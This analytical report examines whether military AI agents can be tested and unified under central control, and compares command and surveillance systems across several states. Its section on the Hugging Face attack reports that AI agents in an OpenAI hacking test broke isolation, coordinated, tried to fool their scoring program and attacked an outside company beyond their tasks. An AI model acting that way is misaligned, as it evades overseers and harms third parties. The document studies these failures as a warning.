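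In June 2026 the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, its project to build AI agents for battle management. Richard and colleagues examined whether such a promise could be kept with existing methods. They reviewed 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts, but did not run any agents themselves.

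Most of these practices depend on the system in service being the same one that testers examined. But an agent's memory can change after testing even if its software doesn't. Suppose an agent updates a fleet's map and carries its notes from one watch to the next. If it wrongly infers that a ship is friendly and saves that inference, the next officer may mistake it for an observation. Because the software version hasn't changed since the test, nothing prompts anyone to test the agent again.

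An agent can also change its priorities for good or bad reasons that a tester can't distinguish by watching what it does. It might move drones away from a bridge because new intelligence shows the bridge no longer matters, or because it has misunderstood the commander's intention. The tester would need to examine what led to the decision.

Groups of agents are even harder to test. One agent might write a sound supply plan while another writes a sound attack plan, but the two plans may require the same trucks to be in different places at the same time. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict. The number of possible groups also grows quickly, from 1,023 with ten agents to more than a million with twenty.

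Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about how a whole system will behave go beyond the published evidence. They think testers could eventually support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a stated mission or needs authorisation before it takes certain actions. One possible method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed its tests. Staff would give this copy some of the same inputs as the agent in service and investigate any differences that emerged in how the two behave.

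These conclusions suggest that a single controller would be harder to justify than many limited tools. Testers can check much of what an agent does if it schedules fuel deliveries, but an agent that directs fuel, aircraft, satellites and missiles can fail in far more ways. However, Richard and colleagues inferred most of the problems from how agents work and how testers describe their methods, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of them.

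### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test of hacking skills that involved tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. Over the next five days these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

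Nobody had told the agents to attack it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how this program worked. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

They also organised themselves. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of the work they received. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that organiser. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

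This still fell short of a unified controlling system. The organiser could not make other agents obey, and the group developed its own signals for "hold", "stop" and "veto". According to the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part, but its refusal did not stop the other 700.

The incident also shows how a group can share a mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got those answers, and spent days looking for ways around this check. Hundreds of agents repeated the assumption to each other and based their plans on it. METR understands that OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

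*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that a single unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The common model may help explain why so many agents behaved alike. But the agents also had similar tasks and read the same messages, so one cannot tell from the incident how much each factor contributed.

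The attack began on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A military commander who took nine days to discover what the force's own software was doing could lose or start a war in that time.

METR's findings have limits. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long records to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms and called for neutral investigators with access and independence like those of the US National Transportation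 Safety Board.

The inquiry also did not establish why the model behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

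Giving agents on a military network separate tasks and forbidding them to communicate may not stop them from working together. A shared piece of software was enough to connect the agents in this case, and their similar goals gave them a reason to cooperate. The two copies of Claude in Payne's game also shared a model, but they had opposing goals and fought. An armed force that runs many agents on one classified network should check what they can all write to and whether they all benefit from the same kind of cheating.

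The incident does not show that agents could spread across separate military networks or take over weapons. These agents were taking a hacking test inside one company's systems, and many had impossible tasks. Guarded gateways and physical gaps between networks would be harder to cross, though agents might still exploit a badly designed gateway. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents were trying to get better scores, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nothing in the reports suggests that they had a lasting plan to control anything.

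### How unreliability could affect unified control

Armed forces have a good reason not to build a unified controlling system while models are unreliable. A commander who sees a planning tool send aircraft to the wrong place every day will not let it control missiles as well. This suggests that the need for human checks will keep military systems separate until models become much more dependable. That could happen quite soon if models keep improving at long tasks, but getting better at software problems will not necessarily give them better judgment in war.

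The opposite concern is that armed forces will connect unreliable models anyway, and that this will turn small errors into large ones. If 50 headquarters all use the same model and data, they may all mistake a fishing fleet for an invasion and order their forces to respond, whereas if they use different software and one makes that mistake, the others may point it out.

Both concerns are reasonable because they involve different kinds of failure. Frequent mistakes are easy to notice, so they discourage people from trusting the system. Rare mistakes that affect every copy are much less likely to appear before the system enters service. Suppose a model makes a disastrous error in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the armed forces then use the model for 10,000 decisions a day, they should expect about one such error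 daily. An enemy who discovered the cause could trigger the error deliberately in every copy at once.

Improving a model may therefore make integration more likely without removing the danger of a shared failure. Officers have a reason to keep checking a model that fails once in 100 decisions, but if it fails once in a million, they may stop checking and combine their systems. The better model would cause fewer accidents in ordinary use, but its rare failures could affect far more forces at once.

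Using models from different suppliers would help if they made different mistakes. Payne's three models came from three companies and played very differently, but none ever made a concession, so replacing one with another would not have corrected that tendency. It may have come from the scenarios, from similar training or from both. An armed force could give all its models the same difficult cases and count how often they make the same mistake, which would be more informative than counting its suppliers.

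The best protections against a shared failure also make unified control harder. They include different models, limited communication between agents, and commanders who can keep their own forces out of an operation. A force that removed them to act faster would be relying on its central model to be right when nobody else could correct it.

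## Whether other states face the same limits

American courts and budget disputes cannot stop another government from building a single controlling system. If these were the main obstacles, China and Russia should be well ahead, because their leaders can overrule most objections. States with very different laws should run into many of the same problems if the obstacles are more general.

### China's plan for joint warfare

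China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a concept similar to CJADC2 called multi-domain precision warfare. According to SpaceNews, the PLA first set it out in 2021, and it combines AI, big data and space technology. The aim is to find the weak points in an enemy's forces and strike them from several directions at once. Against an American aircraft carrier, for example, the weak point might be the tanker aircraft that refuel its fighters. Missile units could hit the tankers' airfield while cyber units disrupted the network that directs the tankers.

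*Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) describes the concept as China's version of CJADC2 or a countermeasure to it. It could be both, because a network that connects American forces would be an obvious target.

SpaceNews reports that China had 36 satellites in 2010 and more than 1,000 by 2024, over 360 of them for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. China now has many more sensors to connect, but these figures don't show how well the PLA can combine the data.

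China has also reorganised this work. At the end of 2015 it put space, cyber and electronic warfare under one Strategic Support Force. In April 2024 Xi Jinping replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, according to Diálogo Américas' *China's Restructured Armed Services Include Force That Seeks Information Dominance*. The Information Support Force builds and runs the network that the other forces use for joint operations (Defense One, 2025). All three forces answer directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The change therefore gave the top leadership more direct control, but it also split up an organisation that had run several kinds of system.

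### What Chinese experts worry about

Chinese specialists have published many doubts about whether the PLA can do all this. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Only 20 were by people affiliated with the PLA, and most of the rest came from the defence industry and civilian universities.

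Many of the complaints about China's military would be familiar in the Pentagon. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that the military still recorded some data on paper, so other units could not use it to train their software. Others said that the services had trouble sharing data, and that drones and other machines often could not send what they collected to a processing centre in real time. Another complaint was that engineers were developing systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards.

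The PLA also has little combat data, unlike American forces, because it has not fought a war for more than four decades. Its exercises are less intense than real fighting, and a model trained on them might fail against an enemy who behaved differently.

Several writers distrusted the AI itself. They worried that commanders would be unable to understand its recommendations, that an enemy could fool it with altered images, and that false alarms could start or escalate a war. These concerns are evidence that Chinese experts are not indifferent to such risks, but they don't show what Chinese commanders think.

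The study probably overstates some of the weaknesses. Bresnick counted a recommendation to develop something as evidence that the PLA lacked it, but researchers also recommend things because they want funding. But censorship may have kept the worst problems out of print. The articles also predate the rapid spread of language models.

Since then the PLA has tried to buy a lot of AI. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, reviews thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including some for software to combine data and support commanders' decisions. These requests show what the PLA wants, but the products may arrive late or not work. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some PLA experts want to build the Chinese model DeepSeek into the whole chain from sensors to command, while some powerful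 institutions remain sceptical.

Nouwens (2025) finds in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step, but a distant one. They hope that simulations will train inexperienced officers and produce data for an eventual "command brain". Simulated battles could partly make up for the lack of real ones, but a model trained on them would also learn any wrong assumptions the designers made about the enemy.

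### The Xinjiang platform

China has gone furthest in joining records about its own people. In Xinjiang, the region where the government has detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how it works, based on a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with it. The process is roughly as follows:

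1. Cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and officials who visit homes all supply data. The platform also monitors electricity use and visits to petrol stations.
2. The platform links these records to each person's national identity number.
3. It looks for behaviour that the authorities consider abnormal. If someone drives a car registered to another person, for example, the platform flags the driver.
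4. The app tells an official to investigate.
5. The official questions the person or inspects a phone, then files a report.

Most of these rules seem to be simple "if this, then that" instructions, and the system needs a great deal of human labour. One official described colleagues' eyes as tired and red from entering data for so long. The government did not need sophisticated AI because it already had enough people who were willing, or frightened enough, to follow up the flags.

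The app also supervises the officials. It records where they are when they submit information, scores how well they complete their tasks, and lets their superiors check on them. An official who ignored a flag would leave a record. That weakens one check on unified control, the chance that lower-ranking people will refuse.

Human Rights Watch studied a version of the app from November 2017 and did not connect to the central system, so it could not tell how that system analysed the data. It also did not know whether the platform was linked to police systems elsewhere in China. The app's menus suggest that it wasn't, because officials looking for a missing person could select "has left Xinjiang", an option that would have been unnecessary if the platform could follow people into other provinces.

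### A patchwork outside Xinjiang

Elsewhere in China, local governments bought surveillance systems separately. ChinaFile analysed about 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020 and found that no single database held all the country's surveillance data. Even an advanced system might lose track of a person who crossed a county line. In 2017, Shawan, a county inside Xinjiang, had 484 cameras feeding several separate systems and was planning a network of 4,791 cameras to connect the village, county and prefecture levels.

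China's leaders ordered local officials to build surveillance systems but let them choose the suppliers. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* adds that no single bureaucracy fully controls surveillance, although the Ministry of Public Security often leads. Conway's law would predict much the same fragmentation in a one-party state as in the Pentagon.

Chinese police have tried to combine their data since at least 2017, when a campaign called "smart policing" encouraged provincial forces to do so, according to *Smart policing with Chinese characters* by NetAskari, a pseudonymous cybersecurity researcher. NetAskari later found an unsecured demonstration version of a police system for Zhangjiakou, which hosted events at the 2022 Winter Olympics. The system combined train seat numbers, photographs from ski-resort gates and records of who met whom, Zheng (2026) reports in *New Chinese surveillance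 leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*. It also held the passport photographs and phone numbers of almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021.

This system shows that at least one city's police could combine such records, though a demonstration is weak evidence of what officers use every day. It also shows the danger of pooling data, because an outsider could open the files.

China's newest surveillance upgrades don't necessarily make the national system more centralised. In the Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) found that police were adding software that can search video for "a woman wearing a red hat" or raise an alarm when a crowd forms. But the 12 tenders reviewed were worth only about 1 million to 10 million yuan per district, which suggests that officials were adding AI to old networks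 instead of rebuilding them. Some officials who were short of money kept their cameras and replaced only the local servers.

More of the analysis now happens in the camera or on those servers, so a national centre could receive alerts instead of video. It would still need every district to describe people and events in a compatible way.

Even if gaps remain between county databases, a government can closely track a few people whom the police already want to watch. The Associated Press (2025) describes a rural family whose train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls all go to the authorities. They have tried to travel to Beijing about 20 times in recent years, and masked men have stopped them, often before they left.

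### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine had much less money than China or the United States but a far more urgent reason to share data. After Russia's first invasion in 2014, volunteers from a drone group called Aerorozvidka began work on what became Delta, a system that shows friendly and enemy positions on a map troops can open on a laptop, tablet or phone. The Defence Ministry later took it over. Delta combines reports from drones, satellites, other sensors and people, including civilians who report Russian troops through a government chatbot. Later additions let headquarters watch drone video and coordinate flights.

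The full-scale invasion of February 2022 removed several obstacles. A year later the government formally approved Delta and allowed it to run on cloud servers outside Ukraine, where Russian missiles could not reach them. Soldiers could also report faults to developers near the front instead of waiting for the next contract.

Ukraine also rewards units for sharing data. Drone units earn points when they upload video of a confirmed hit, and can exchange the points for more drones. This deals with the budget problem that hampers American services, because the unit that supplies the data gets something back. But it could also encourage crews to pursue targets that earn points over less visible ones that matter more, such as a supply route.

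The work took years, even in a war for survival. The Defence Ministry announced only in August 2025 that Delta was in use at all levels of the forces. Units had adopted other tools, such as the artillery app Kropyva, so some had to work with several systems. In December 2022 Ukraine's cyber response team warned that hackers were sending Delta users fake security updates containing malware. Delta also depends on internet links, often through Starlink.

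Delta mostly provides a shared picture and shared data (levels 1 and 2 on the five-level scale), although its drone-planning tools go further. Ukraine's success suggests that urgency can overcome many technical and budget problems, but it gives little reason to think that brigades would also give up control of their drones.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used AI to produce targets in Gaza. Of its two best-known systems, outsiders can confirm much more about Gospel than about Lavender. The Israeli army described Gospel on its own website in November 2023 as a tool that quickly generates recommended targets for an analyst to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, said Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before, but he gave no figures for accuracy.

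Most of what is known about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In April 2024 they told Yuval Abraham, a journalist for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said a sample check had found it about 90% accurate, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that early in the war the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were likely to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

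If all this is right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, and one officer could have reviewed the entire list in 206 hours. But Abraham's sources did not say that the army attacked everyone on it, and nobody has published the sample.

The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. An earlier lecture, given in February 2023, casts some doubt on the first statement. In it, an officer who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that started with known Hamas members and searched for similar people. He also said that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that such software existed, but not the claims about 20-second reviews or permitted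 civilian deaths.

Integration is easier in Israel because its army, navy and air force all answer to one General Staff, and its intelligence services have collected data on Gaza for decades. Yet these advantages did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The army's own inquiry concluded that it had misjudged what Hamas intended to do. More data cannot correct that kind of error if nobody questions the assumption behind it.

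### Russia's command software

Russia began work on a common command system for its ground forces around 2000. It was supposed to show a brigade's commanders where their own and enemy units were and to carry orders between them. Progress was slow, and the airborne troops adopted a separate system called Andromeda-D. The Defence Ministry opened a national command centre in Moscow in 2014, but during the 2022 invasion many units still used ordinary radios and mobile phones that Ukraine could intercept.

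Russian troops then improvised, much as the Ukrainians had. Some drone crews shared live video through Discord, an American chat service popular with gamers. In October 2024 Russia's communications regulator blocked Discord, and pro-war bloggers complained that the troops had no adequate replacement. The Russian government faces few legal limits, yet one of its own agencies disrupted the army's data-sharing by trying to control the internet.

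False reports are another obstacle. In November 2024 Russian bloggers said that the defence ministry had removed a senior general after his command falsely reported capturing villages near Siversk. Software can put such a claim on every commander's map within seconds. If officers expect to be punished for bad news, a faster network may only spread false reports of success more quickly.

### Comparing the states

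The ratings below are rough judgements, and those for China and Russia are the least certain because both governments hide so much.

| State | Legal limits | Rivalry between organisations | Leaders' fear of disloyalty | Wartime urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong on domestic records, weaker on targeting | Strong | Low | Moderate |
| China | Weak | Strong, especially between local governments | High | Low |
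| Ukraine | Loosened during the war | Moderate | Low | Extreme |
| Israel | Moderate | Lower, under one General Staff | Low | High |
| Russia | Weak | Strong | High | High |

Strong legal limits are more particular to the United States than the other obstacles are. American courts have stopped some agencies from pooling data, but no Chinese court could stop the police from combining tax, travel and phone records. The lack of courts with that power helps explain the mass surveillance in Xinjiang, but it has not led to a single national database in China.

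Rivalry and incompatible systems appear almost everywhere. Urgency helps overcome them, as it has in Ukraine, though Russia has been less successful at overcoming them in the same war. One possible reason is that Ukrainian developers could work directly with soldiers, while Russian officials wanted to control the tools as well as use them. Five countries are too few to settle this, and they differ in size, wealth and the kind of war they expect.

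### Rulers who fear coups

Some rulers divide their forces on purpose. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), by the RAND researcher James Quinlivan, describes how rulers did this in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. They built second armies to balance the regular one, had several security agencies watch everyone, including each other, and gave key posts to relatives and members of trusted groups. Saddam Hussein, for instance, had a Republican Guard to protect him from the army and a Special Republican Guard to protect him from both.

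Dividing a military into independent forces can make a coup harder, but it can also make a joint operation more likely to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plotter has a 10% chance of winning over any one force, and that each force has a 90% chance of doing its part in a war. With three independent forces instead of one, the chance of success falls from 10% to 0.1% for a coup that needs all three, and from 90% to about 73% for an operation that needs all three.

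Real forces are less independent than this, and dividing them can create new risks. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that rival security forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one can provoke an attempt by officers who feel threatened. A separate force can also rebel, as the Wagner mercenary group did in Russia in June 2023. The Kremlin had allowed Wagner to grow outside the army, and the group seized a military headquarters in Rostov and marched towards Moscow.

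China relies more on watching its officers than on building rival armies. Political commissars share authority with commanders throughout the PLA. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) notes that the Information Support Force's commissar, rather than its commander, gave the speech at the force's launch. Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by the US military, reports a claim that the force's major mission is to ensure that the PLA never turns against the Communist Party. That claim goes further than the public evidence, but whoever runs an army's network is well placed to notice a plot or join one.

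Xi clearly doubts some of his generals. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon found widespread removals of generals and admirals, some not previously public. The Party had expelled nine senior officers that October, including one of the Central Military Commission's two vice-chairmen.

AI could let such a leader centralise without trusting more people. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, PLA leaders might seek AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty. Software could compare officers' messages, movements and spending, much as the Xinjiang app is used to supervise officials.

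However, a ruler who relied on AI would still have to trust the engineers who build the system and the guards who protect it. A plotter who captured the only control centre would gain control of everything at once, whereas Saddam's rivals would have had to defeat several forces. A cautious ruler might therefore keep two separate systems under different people, each able to block the other, and give up some military efficiency for personal safety. The danger that the ruler himself would use AI to stage a coup would grow if he came to trust the machines more than any human rival.

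Centralisation could also make the AI less useful. Bresnick, quoted in CSET's *How AI is Changing Warfare*, says that China's centralised decision-making might impede its use of AI to support decisions. A tool that gives a junior officer a good option in ten seconds saves little time if the officer must wait an hour for permission to act on it.

### Why one worldwide system is less likely

A government can order its own services to share a network, but no one has that authority over the United States, China and Russia. A worldwide controlling system would need at least two of them to let someone else direct their weapons and to give up the right to refuse. Even NATO's members, who share a version of Maven, keep command of their own forces.

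Rivals also design their systems to survive and defeat each other's. Multi-domain precision warfare is meant to find the weak points in a network like CJADC2, so neither side could safely connect to the other. The PLA's interest in DeepSeek is consistent with this, since the Chinese military could not safely depend on an American supplier.

Several national systems, each with its own leaders and software, are much more likely than a single merged one. One country might still conquer the others, or a single AI model might secretly influence several of them, but either would have to overcome defences that rival countries have strong reasons to strengthen.

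That would prevent a world dictatorship but not a war between the systems. Nouwens warns that AI-enabled command in the PLA would probably raise the risk of escalation, because outsiders would understand less about how the PLA made decisions and what data it used. If Chinese missile launchers suddenly moved during a crisis, American officers might not know whether a general had ordered the move or a program had misread a radar signal, and their own software might already be recommending a response.
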